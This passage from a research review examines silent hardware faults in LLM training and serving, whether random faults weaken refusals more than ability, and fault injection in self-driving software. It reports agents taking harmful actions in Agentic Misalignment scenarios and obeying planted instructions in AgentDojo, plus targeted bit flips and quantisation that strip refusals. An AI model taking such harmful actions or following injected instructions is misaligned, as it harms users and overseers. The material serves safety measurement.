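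Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, observed this drift on real faulty hardware. They used 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service for silent corruption, paired each with a healthy machine, and ran identical training on both. The errors in the gradients were at most 5.1% of the gradient's overall size. During pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, the loss on every faulty machine looked the same as on its healthy partner, but the weights moved steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then drifted about as fast as most of the others. This suggests that a small error is enough to start the drift and that ordinary training then widens it.

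Drift by itself does not make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a test of everyday reasoning, most of the models trained on faulty machines scored about 90%, the same as the model trained on a healthy machine. Their answers typically differed from the healthy model's on around 5% of questions, which is less than the 6.7% that changed when a healthy machine trained on the same data in a different order.

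The exception was one machine, where the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning and the finished model scored zero on CosmosQA. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier, but their models recovered because enough training remained. Developers often train refusals in a late stage like this one, but Ma and colleagues measured only accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

An Amazon study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, also used real faulty hardware. It found that corruption does more harm when training is already unstable, and that larger models could end up with "not a number" values. Limiting the size of each gradient reduced the drop in performance but did not prevent those values.

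### Simulated training faults

Faulty machines are scarce and unpredictable, so other researchers simulate them. Tyagi and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million weights, 7,664 times in total. In each run, one of 16 H100s had a simulated defect. The team took the error patterns from a detailed simulation of the H100's circuits and used only those that the chip's own checks would miss.

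Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. The table shows what happened to the smaller model in the other runs. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Format | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 training crashed most often but almost never produced a model with hidden damage, so its failures are preferable for anyone worried about such damage.

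In some runs the loss looked normal while the weights drifted. Tyagi and colleagues tested such runs of the larger model in BF16 on the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word in a story, and the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The drifted models scored lower than fault-free ones on both. This is the most direct evidence that a training fault can reduce ability without affecting the loss noticeably. But both tests are hard for a model this small, so small differences in score deserve some caution.

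Defects that struck in up to 1% of training steps left perplexity unchanged, but damage appeared at 5% and above. The ByteDance GPU that spoiled one training run in 50 must have had an error rate far below that level, though some of the defective GPUs studied by Zheng and colleagues gave a wrong result every time.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* used NVBit, a tool that alters a GPU's instructions while a program runs, to flip bits during matrix multiplication. The main tests trained a model with 60 million weights on a single L40S GPU, with faults in one of every ten steps. Only flips in exponent bits raised the loss noticeably. But in every faulty run, including those with a normal loss, the weights diverged from those of the matching fault-free run.

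*TrainSDC* measured which errors fade during training and which last. It corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of training steps, in two models with about 130 million weights. Faults in the keys and queries, which attention compares to determine which earlier tokens matter, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest change at the end of training. Faults in the perceptrons caused bigger jumps in the loss, which later steps mostly repaired.

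The studies disagree about which calculations are most vulnerable. In the NVBit study, nearly all the harm to the loss came from the backward pass, which computes the gradients, while *TrainSDC* found lasting harm from both the forward and backward passes. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the weights' gradients did little harm. Averaging explains part of the disagreement, since their runs averaged gradients across 16 GPUs, which diluted the errors, and the NVBit study used only one GPU.

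All three studies used far higher fault rates than commercial training, far smaller models, or both. They show convincingly that weights can be damaged even when the loss is normal, but they give little idea of how often commercial models contain such damage. None of them tested refusals.

### Heat, voltage, age and radiation

Silent defects often appear after a GPU has entered service. Among the cases that Zheng and colleagues confirmed, 25% appeared in tests before deployment, 25% in the first two months of use, another 10% within six months, and 40% at around one year. Once errors started, they usually became more frequent. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that sustained heavy computation slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

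These percentages describe only the GPUs that failed. Without the number of healthy GPUs of each age, they cannot show whether a GPU's risk of failure rises during its first year. The timeline also ends at about a year, but many data-centre GPUs stay in use for longer.

Heat and voltage can trigger intermittent faults, but Zheng and colleagues saw no unusual temperatures or clock speeds on their defective GPUs, so an operator cannot expect a faulty GPU to look overheated. One machine that Ma and colleagues tested rarely made errors when their software paused it after each part of a calculation to compare results, but it made errors at every step with fewer pauses. The machine probably drew more power and ran hotter when it paused less, but the experiment did not separate those effects.

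Edge devices may face worse conditions. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPID-DNN* that designers of these devices often lower the voltage to save power and leave out protective circuits. Heat and ageing add to the risk. But their experiments flip bits in simulated image classifiers at rates the researchers chose, so they do not measure how often real devices fail. Data-centre rates are a poor substitute because, without ECC, even the single-bit errors that a data-centre GPU would correct reach the network.

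Radiation seems to be a minor cause of silent errors on the ground. The NVBit study describes radiation-induced errors as comparatively rare on Earth but predicts that they will matter more if companies build data centres in space. The ByteDance record supports the claim about Earth. All 18 incidents came from lasting defects, even though AEGIS could also have caught a one-off error from a particle strike, at least in the calculations it compared.

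Researchers place chips in a particle beam to study the effects of radiation more quickly. The older NVIDIA study *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* aimed high-energy neutrons at the HBM2 of a data-centre GPU and found unexpected intermittent errors. They came from memory cells that the beam had damaged, and would not occur in normal use. Beam tests can therefore overstate the error rate in the field unless researchers separate out the errors caused by this damage.

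### What the records leave out

No fleet record described here includes a test of refusals, policy-following or resistance to planted instructions. ByteDance's engineers compared numbers and watched the loss, and the supercomputer studies counted log messages and failed jobs. If one of these faults had weakened a model's refusals, the records would not show it.

The silent-corruption rates also come entirely from training. Operators have strong reasons to look for silent errors there, since one faulty GPU can spoil a job that uses thousands. The errors are also easier to find in training, because engineers can repeat a step exactly and compare the results. When a deployed model answers users, the server handles many separate requests and often picks tokens at random, so a slightly odd answer rarely leads anyone to suspect the hardware. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*,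 a talk about the company's own work on the problem, calls the effect of silent errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood".

### A rough estimate of exposure

A published training rate can still give a rough idea of how many users' responses silent faults might touch. If λ is the number of silent faults per GPU-hour, *T* the average time from a fault until someone reloads the weights, and *R* the number of responses per hour, then

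affected responses per GPU-hour = λ × *T* × *R*

Most of the inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 5.1 × 10^(−7) | ByteDance's rate, assuming that GPUs fail as often when answering users as in training |
| *T* | 84 hours | Assumes a reload once a week and faults at random times in between |
| *R* | 1,000 per hour | Assumed, with the whole model on one GPU |
| Effect of each fault | One wrong weight until the reload | Assumed, and pessimistic |

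The result is

5.1 × 10^(−7) × 84 × 1,000 ≈ 0.043 affected responses per GPU-hour

or about one response in 23,000. This share does not depend on *R*, because a busier GPU produces more affected responses and more responses overall. If the model needed eight GPUs, a fault on any of them could affect the answer, and the share would rise to about one in 2,900.

With one model per GPU, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would produce 240 million responses a day, of which about 10,000 would be affected. The affected responses would be very unevenly spread, because on average fewer than one GPU in the fleet would hold a wrong weight at any moment.

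"Affected" means only that the model used a wrong weight. In random-flip tests, flips in the top exponent bit, one of the 16 bits in a BF16 weight, caused most of the harm. If only those flips did harm, they would damage about one response in 370,000, and many of those responses would be gibberish.

The pessimistic assumption about each fault's effect is also the least realistic. Seven of the eight machines that Lei and colleagues examined had defects in arithmetic, not in stored weights, and reloading a model does not repair a circuit. For these defects, *T* is the time until the operator removes the GPU. Meta (2025) describes a testing programme that covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. With 60 days between tests that always catch the defect, a faulty GPU would stay in service for 30 days, or 720 hours, on average. ByteDance found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, so the share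 of responses from a faulty GPU would be

(13 / 35,000,000) × 720 ≈ 0.00027

or about one in 3,700. In practice tests miss some defects, which would raise the share.

Most of those responses would probably be correct, because a faulty GPU gets only some calculations wrong. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the training work that had exposed each defect, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million replays. Errors could therefore appear in nearly all the responses from faulty GPUs or in practically none. Estimating how many responses would break a safety rule also requires the probability that such an error turns a refusal into compliance, which no fleet record provides.

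## Do faults damage safety behaviour more than ability?

Faults probably don't damage safety behaviour more than ability on average, although few researchers have tested this. In the largest experiment so far, random faults hardly changed how often software agents obeyed instructions planted by an attacker. Harmful actions became more common in one of three models, but by too little to rule out chance. One fault seemed to weaken a model's defences while leaving its ability intact, and nobody knows how common such faults are.

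### How to measure a selective loss

Selective safety loss is a fall in safety behaviour that the loss of ability does not explain. To measure it, researchers give the model the same requests with and without the fault, keeping all other settings the same. The requests should include harmful ones that the model ought to refuse and others that test its ability, so that researchers measure safety and ability under the same fault.

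The researchers then label each response to a harmful request as a refusal, compliance or incoherent text. They leave out every request that produced incoherent text, in the clean runs as well as the faulted ones. If *s* is the share of safe responses and *a* the share of ordinary tasks done correctly, one simple measure is

selective loss = (*a* with fault / *a* without) − (*s* with fault / *s* without)

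Suppose a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 76% and refusals from 90% to 72%. The model keeps 95% of its ability but only 80% of its refusals, so the selective loss is 15 percentage points.

Whether faults appear to damage safety behaviour more than ability depends heavily on which requests the test includes. After a small disturbance, a model that always got easy sums right will probably still do so, but it may comply with a borderline request that it only just refused before. A test that compares easy sums with borderline requests would therefore show more damage to safety behaviour even if safety behaviour were no more fragile than anything else. For a fair comparison, the fault-free model should be about as reliable on the ability questions as on the harmful requests.

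Researchers also need to know how much a model's responses vary without any fault. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. Researchers who compare only one clean run and one faulted run per prompt could easily attribute such changes to the fault.

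Removing the randomness only partly helps. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made three small models always take the highest-scoring token and supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, which left many replies close to the line between complying and refusing. Rounding the models' weights to 8 bits then barely affected how well they predicted text, but it changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of the harmful requests, depending on the model. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. Researchers testing faults should therefore include a harmless disturbance like this for comparison, and report the net change in the rate instead of the number of changed verdicts.

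### How gibberish distorts a safety score

A model that writes gibberish neither refuses nor helps, and scoring rules differ in how they count gibberish. In an invented example, an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model before and after a fault.

| Response | Clean | Faulted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 900 | 510 |
| Compliance | 100 | 90 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 400 |

A rule that detects harmful content flags 10% of the clean responses and 9% of the faulted ones, so the fault seems to have made the model slightly safer. A rule that counts every response without a refusal phrase as harmful gives a rise from 10% to 49%. Among the 600 requests that still got a coherent response, the model complied with 15%. If it complied with 10% of those same requests before the fault, its compliance rate on them rose by half. The first rule misses that rise, and the second greatly overstates it.

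Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Aligned but Fragile*. They added random noise to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and gave it harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They scored the responses with HarmBench's own classifier, with Llama Guard 3 (a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe), and by checking only whether each response opened with a refusal phrase.

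When Liu and colleagues raised the noise from the second-highest level to the highest, the share of responses rated harmful fell from 25.7% to 23.3% with the HarmBench classifier, but rose from 37.3% to 62.7% with Llama Guard and from 31.5% to 56.0% with the phrase check. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 15.9 to 22.3, compared with 8.3 without noise, so its writing was probably getting worse. Rambling or garbled replies would contain neither a refusal phrase nor useful harmful content, which would fit the rise in the phrase-check score and the fall in the HarmBench score. It is less clear why Llama Guard would classify such replies as unsafe. Liu and colleagues did not label incoherent replies separately, so this explanation is a guess.

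Even coherent replies can be hard to score. Kaya cut replies off after 128 tokens and labelled a sample by hand. Based on those labels, an estimated 38% of one model's replies were harmful, but the automatic judge marked only 21% as harmful. The judge tended to count a reply only if the harmful content had already appeared, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it.

### Random faults in software agents

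Coalson and colleagues showed in PrisonBreak that a few targeted bit flips can remove language models' refusals while leaving their ability nearly intact. But they chose those bits from among billions for exactly this effect, so we can't infer from the result how often a random fault would do the same.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about random faults. The researchers tested three open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B and IBM's Granite4.1-30B, as agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In each faulted run, they used software to flip two bits in one randomly chosen weight, which stayed wrong until the run ended. The experiment shows what happens when such a fault gets past ECC. The researchers completed 6,814 runs on 218 tasks. Over 2,400 runs were clean and over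 4,300 were faulted.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. HomeBench contains commands for a smart home. In AgentDojo, an agent handles a user's request while some of the data it reads contains instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Agentic Misalignment puts an agent in fictional workplace scenarios where it has a reason and an opportunity to do harm.

Agents sometimes recovered from bad output. On AgentDojo, agents running the two Qwen models still completed the user's task after about a quarter of malformed tool calls, and those running Granite did so after 3.3%. These agents saw that nothing had changed, or compared the call with the tool's specification, and then tried again. No agent recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its length limit. Token storms occurred in 11.3% of faulted runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 4.8% with Granite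 and 1.3% with Qwen3.8-27B. The rate for Qwen3.6-27B is close to the 12.5% chance that either of two random bit flips hits the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight.

Some of the reported errors probably have little to do with faults. Rubey and colleagues report a 61.4% rate of malformed tool calls for Qwen3.8-27B. But most random two-bit faults have no noticeable effect, so the model very likely makes many malformed calls without faults too.

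Across the benchmarks, the models wrote 38.0% more tokens on average with faults. Runs with token storms accounted for 96.0% of the extra tokens, and no agent recovered from a token storm. These figures suggest that recovery explains little of the increase, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to recovery. On HomeBench, average output rose by 51.3% while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

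A few faults made the agent produce fluent, valid actions that were wrong. It misread a number in one case, updated a transaction without justification in another, and reported a problem to the wrong recipient in a third. Software that checks only an action's format would accept all three.

The next table gives the averages for safety behaviour, with task success on AgentDojo for comparison. Each cell shows the clean rate and then the faulted rate, in per cent.

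| Measure | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacker's instruction succeeds | 32.7 → 32.5 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 51.3 → 49.7 |
| AgentDojo: user's task succeeds | 56.0 → 52.3 | 51.0 → 57.0 | 32.0 → 28.4 |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful action | 33.3 → 42.2 | 5.6 → 3.4 | 5.6 → 4.5 |
| Agentic Misalignment: classifier finds harm | 38.9 → 46.7 | 11.1 → 6.7 | 5.6 → 4.5 |

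To keep broken runs from distorting the attack rates, Rubey and colleagues counted only pairs in which the agent read the planted instruction and completed the user's task both with and without the fault. This rule filters out gibberish well, but it may also exclude some successful attacks, because an agent that follows the attacker's instruction may neglect the user's task.

### Are the average changes larger than chance?

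The rise in harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% is probably measured against very few clean runs. Rubey and colleagues don't report how many runs they used for each percentage, but every clean rate for Agentic Misalignment is a multiple of one eighteenth, and the faulted rates fit totals of 89 or 90. If there were 18 clean runs and 90 faulted ones, Qwen3.6-27B took a harmful action in 6 of the clean runs and 38 of the faulted ones.

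If faults made no difference, the common rate *p* would be about 44/108, or 0.41. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would then be

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/18 + 1/90)) ≈ 0.127

The observed difference is 8.9 points, or 0.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 33, so the experiment can't rule out a serious effect either.

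The real totals may be higher, because the paper describes 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs per task. With about 180 clean and 320 faulted runs, which matches the study's overall ratio, a rise of 8.9 points would just be statistically significant at the 5% level. This assumes the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario provide less information than the same number of different scenarios. Qwen3.6-27B was also the only one of three models to get worse.

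The attack rates on AgentDojo changed by even less. Granite's fell by 1.6 points, the largest change of the three. Assuming independent runs, the standard error would be about 1.3 points even if all 6,814 runs had gone into that one comparison, so the fall could be noise. Task success rose by six points with faults in Qwen3.8-27B, which is probably noise too, since random damage is unlikely to have improved the model.

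Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation. Their current evidence does not show that random faults change safety behaviour on average.

### One fault that weakened a model's defences

As with ability, an average can hide a rare fault with a large effect, and Rubey and colleagues may have found one. They took one random fault that had caused Qwen3.6-27B to obey a planted instruction, put it back into the model, and ran the damaged model on all the AgentDojo samples. The attacker's success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while the success rate on the user's tasks rose slightly, from 56.0% to 58.0%. On the samples set in the messaging program Slack, the attacker's success rate rose from 57.0% to 92.0%.

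Rubey and colleagues selected this fault after it had caused a failure, so it can't be used to estimate how many random faults behave this way. But the selection doesn't account for the replay result. The percentages suggest about 100 samples, so the original failure could explain only about one of the 12 points.

Chance is harder to rule out. If each group had 100 independent samples, a rise from 31 to 43 would be about 1.8 standard errors, and a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. But both runs used the same samples, so a paired test could give much stronger evidence if nearly all the changed results went in the attacker's favour. The paper does not give the result for each sample, which that test requires. The Slack result looks more convincing, but Rubey and colleagues singled it out for its especially large effect, so it is less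 surprising than it seems.

The replay is still the best example of what selective safety loss from a random fault would look like. The agent would do its job as well as before, so an ability test would show no problem, but an attacker would succeed more often. Measuring how often this happens would require replaying faults chosen without knowing their effects, rather than faults chosen because they caused failures.

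### Flips in an operator's instructions

Yamamoto and Matsuura applied the same flips to three ability tasks and one safety task, so their results allow a more direct comparison. They corrupted the part of Qwen3-8B's KV cache that holds instructions shared by all requests. They flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit of one number at a time, at 30 random places. Neither kind of flip made the output incoherent, which avoids the problem of scoring gibberish.

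In the safety task, a software firm's assistant had to decline medical questions. The task included only questions that the model answered when this rule was absent, to make sure that each refusal came from the rule. The table gives the results for the mantissa bit. "Harmed" means that a correct response became wrong or, on the safety task, that the assistant made a medical claim of its own.

| Task | Responses changed | Responses harmed, per 1,000 | Harmed share of changed responses |
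|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 2.9 | 2.3% |
| Declining medical questions | 17% | 4.5 | about 2.6% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 38 | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 3.1 | 59% |

The last two figures for medical questions follow from the paper's counts of 12 harmed responses in 2,670 tests. A changed response was about as likely to break the medical rule as a changed program was to fail. Faults in the sign bit gave similar results, with 9 harmed responses on the safety task and 17 on the programming task.

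The results for trivia questions were different, probably because almost any change to a short answer makes it a different answer. The scoring exaggerated the effect somewhat because it marked some correct but unusually worded answers as wrong. By Yamamoto and Matsuura's own reading, the harmed share for trivia was 47%.

All 12 safety failures occurred on two of the 89 medical questions, although 11 of the 30 flips caused at least one. One was the question about a stiff neck. On the other, the assistant declined as required but then added that redness can indicate an infection that needs treatment. With failures on only two questions, the share of such questions that a flip could affect could plausibly be from 0.3% to 8%. That range is too wide to show whether the safety rule was more or less fragile than programming.

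The most useful finding is that faults mainly harmed responses to requests that sometimes got wrong answers even without faults. Before injecting any faults, Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each request and called a request fragile if any answer was wrong. In the trivia test shown in the table, 11% of the questions were fragile, and they accounted for all 204 harmed responses. In the reasoning test, fragile questions made up half of the tests and 627 of the 659 harmed responses. All 12 safety failures also involved fragile requests, though Yamamoto and Matsuura did not check the sampled answers on that task by hand.

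So a flip of this kind seems to change the model's response where it was already close to changing, whether the request concerns history, code or medical advice. If that holds generally, the number of safety failures depends mainly on how many requests the model only just refuses. The medical questions were designed to be borderline, so they probably include more such requests than ordinary traffic does.

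Ordinary variation can change responses as often as a flip does. When Yamamoto and Matsuura grouped the requests differently for processing, without any fault, 17% of the replies to medical questions changed and none broke the rule. This does not show that flips are worse, because each of the 89 questions was tested only once this way, and the flips' failure rate would produce only 0.4 failures on average in that many tests.

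### Evidence from noise, quantisation and pruning

Many more researchers have disturbed a model's weights in other ways and tested its refusals. Some add random noise, while others study quantisation, which rounds each weight to fit in fewer bits, or pruning, which removes weights. If safety behaviour were especially fragile, it should start to decline before ability does.

Liu and colleagues measured both safety behaviour and ability in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows their results converted to relative losses, in per cent. The unmodified model averaged 67.8% accuracy on 11 standard tasks, and between 87% and 92% of its responses to harmful requests counted as safe, depending on the scorer.

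| Change to the model | Accuracy lost | Safe responses lost, HarmBench classifier | Safe responses lost, Llama Guard | Safe responses lost, phrase check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation noise, weakest | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Activation noise, second-weakest | 10.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Activation noise, strongest | 23.5 | 14.2 | 59.3 | 49.2 |
| Weight noise, weakest | 4.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
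| Weight noise, strongest | 11.6 | 6.7 | 15.3 | 17.3 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 3.6 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 17.3 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 32.3 |

Mild random noise reduced accuracy and safe responses by almost the same proportion, regardless of the scorer. The scorers' results differ only under stronger disturbances, where incoherent replies could be causing scoring errors. By contrast, rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced safe responses by about 11% but accuracy by only 3.6%.

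Noise resembles hardware faults more closely than rounding does, because a random fault doesn't depend on a weight's value, while a rounding error does. Kaya tested whether this difference matters by comparing the real rounding error with random changes of the same size in the two models whose behaviour had shifted after rounding to 4 bits.

The two models shifted in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies 6.2 points more often, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals) 10.3 points less often. Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not simply become safer. The random changes had almost no average effect (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama), and both intervals included zero.

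Individual random changes did shift behaviour, moving Llama's compliance by −7.3, −6.0, −1.0, +0.3, +0.8 and +6.5 points in six draws. Some of that spread is measurement noise, but the pattern resembles what Rubey and colleagues found in agents, with an average close to zero and an occasional larger shift. Kaya also reversed the sign of the real rounding error, and the estimated effect on each model reversed too. The effect of an error therefore depends on its direction as well as its size, and a random error is about as likely to strengthen refusals as to weaken them.

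The main evidence that safety behaviour is especially fragile comes from other work on quantisation. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of six models and several number formats, including 45 compressed versions. In nine of the 45, text quality improved or fell by less than two points, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two common ways of rounding weights to 4 bits. The other two were among the 34 versions in the GGUF family of formats, and both used very low precision.

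These losses are large, but the measure of quality was weak. It compared the wording and meaning of the model's text with reference answers. For one version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, the quality score rose by 8.5 points after compression while refusals fell by 68 points. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model much more capable, so the higher score probably reflected a change in style. The safety judge also had to label every response as refusal or compliance, with no label for gibberish. In two other versions, quality and refusals both fell sharply, as would be expected from ordinary damage.

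Tests of nominally similar models can also disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ cut refusals in Llama-3.2-3B by about 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ version of a model with the same name complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original. The two tests used different prompts, and the rounding errors may have differed too. Kadadekar and Kaya both found little effect from Q4_K_M, a popular GGUF format that uses roughly 4 to 5 bits per weight.

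Earlier studies were also inconsistent. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes cases in which rounding erased safeguards without noticeably raising perplexity. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and mentions work in which moderate rounding made models more resistant to jailbreaks.

Pruning is a poorer guide to the effects of hardware faults, because people prune weights that seem unimportant, while faults can affect any weight. The scores used for pruning also do not reliably identify the layers where a disturbance does most harm. Liu and colleagues found that two such scores often pointed to different layers from those where noise or rounding most weakened refusals.

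### Special fragility or ordinary damage?

Refusals are plausibly easy to break because developers usually add them late, through small adjustments to a model that already has most of its abilities. Kaya cites research suggesting that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single direction (one particular pattern of values) in the model's activations. A small error in the right place might therefore change a whole reply. Kadadekar found that neurons linked to safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons.

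None of these explanations predicts failures well. The extra error in safety-linked neurons did not distinguish the dangerous compressed models from the others. The refusal direction hardly moved in any of the AWQ and GPTQ versions that Kadadekar examined, including some whose refusals had collapsed. Kaya found that rounding did shift the models' activations along that direction, but similar shifts appeared in versions that behaved normally. Late training is not unique to refusals either. Developers also use it to improve mathematics and coding, and experiments that move a model's weights in random directions suggest that these skills, like safety, degrade sooner than basic language ability.

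The evidence therefore suggests that random faults, on average, weaken safety behaviour through general damage to the model. Under mild noise, safety and accuracy fell together. Bit flips in cached instructions broke a safety rule about as often as they broke programs, and mostly affected requests on which the model was already unreliable. The large selective losses of safety behaviour came from targeted bit flips and certain kinds of rounding, neither of which is random.

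Ordinary damage could still be a safety problem, partly because a very reliable model has little room to improve. If a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, a random disturbance can hardly raise that rate but can easily lower it. The random changes in Kaya's experiment may have cancelled out partly because the original models complied with many requests (45% of the jailbreak prompts in Llama's case), so refusals had plenty of room to rise or fall.

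A rare hardware fault might also damage safety behaviour while leaving ability intact. Noise and rounding change every weight slightly, whereas a hardware fault typically changes one weight. Most such changes are too small to matter, and many of the rest are large enough to produce gibberish. To damage only safety behaviour, a fault would have to hit a particular weight, or cause an error of a particular size, that changes the model's decisions but keeps its text coherent. Rubey and colleagues may have found one such case among more than 4,300 faulted runs, but they replayed only that one fault across the whole AgentDojo benchmark, so there could be many others or none.

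## What happens when the faulty network controls a machine?

A random, brief fault is usually not dangerous, because a car, drone or robot makes many decisions a second and each new one can correct the last. Thousands of random faults in driving software caused no collision in simulation. A wrong stored weight is more serious because it can affect every later decision, and a few chosen bit flips are enough to make a simulated car leave its lane.

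### Why a wrong output need not be a hazard

Driving software works in a loop. Perception, usually a set of neural networks, finds lanes, vehicles and people in the sensor data. Planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports that production systems repeat this loop 60 to 100 times a second. At a motorway speed of 33.5 metres per second, a car travels 30 to 60 centimetres before the next command replaces a wrong one.

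Other parts of the software can compensate for errors too. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, so one can make up for another, and tracking keeps an object in the software's model of the road even if it goes undetected in one frame. The controller limits sudden changes in the commands. The software can also undo the effects of a fault without recognising it. When Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row, the car sped up, and the software then braked until the extra speed was gone.

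Whether an error matters also depends on how much room the car has. Jha and colleagues express this as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop at its hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe while δ is positive, both ahead and to the sides. In one of their examples, another car cuts in on a motorway and δ drops from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, δ falls below zero, and braking can no longer prevent a crash. A moment earlier, the same fault would have had 20 metres of margin to use up.

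A simulated run counted as hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

### Searching for the dangerous moment

Jha and colleagues first injected random faults, flipping one or two bits in the results of GPU instructions while NVIDIA's DriveAV software drove through three simulated motorway scenarios. Of 2,400 such faults, 1.9% changed a driving command and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. In all, they injected about 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a hazard. The crashes and hangs still matter because a moving car needs a backup system to take over, whereas a data centre can stop the faulty program.

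They then searched for dangerous faults with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable depends on others. They trained it on simulated drives with and without faults. For each frame of a fault-free drive, the search took a possible error, such as full throttle or a missing pedestrian, and predicted the car's speed and heading one step later. It recalculated the stopping distance and kept the error if δ went from positive to zero or below.

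With 41 kinds of error and 2,400 frames, each scenario had 98,400 possible faults. Simulating all the faults in one scenario, at nine minutes each, would have taken 615 days. The search took under four hours to cover three scenarios driven by Baidu's Apollo software, and it picked out 561 faults. Simulating those took about another 54 hours. Of the 561 faults, 460 caused hazards, and 95% of the hazards were collisions with a pedestrian. All 460 came from 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically those in which a pedestrian first appeared in the software's model of the road or the car began to brake.

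Comparing 460 hazards with none exaggerates the advantage of searching. The search set the outputs of Apollo's modules directly to extreme values, whereas the GPU bit flips were in different software, and about 98% of them never reached its outputs. The 460 hazards also don't give a rate, since nobody knows how often a hardware fault would produce those errors.

### What this means for estimating rare harms

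Random testing is a slow way to show that a harm is rare. If *N* random tests produce no hazard, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*N*, which is one in 800 for the 2,400 GPU faults. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million tests without a hazard, which would take over 28 years of simulation at five minutes each.

The reason is that most tests happen at harmless moments. The overall chance that a random fault causes a hazard is

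*P* = Σ *p*_s × *h*_s

where *p*_s is the share of driving time spent in situation *s* and *h*_s is the chance that a fault in that situation causes a hazard. In the Apollo drives, the critical frames made up 0.9% of the total. If the search missed nothing, 99% of random tests would fall in frames where no single error of the kinds it considered could do harm. Injecting random faults only in the critical frames, as Jha and colleagues suggest, would produce about 106 times as many hazards per test. Multiplying the result by 0.9% would then give the overall rate for those drives. For real roads, researchers would also need to know how often such situations occur, and three simulated drives can't tell them.

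### When the fault stays in the network

Later frames offer less protection when the fault persists, as it does with a defective circuit or a flipped weight. When Jha and colleagues corrupted random module outputs for 10 to 100 frames in a row, Apollo's greatest drift from the lane centre rose from 0.34 to 0.7 metres, close to the 0.8-metre limit.

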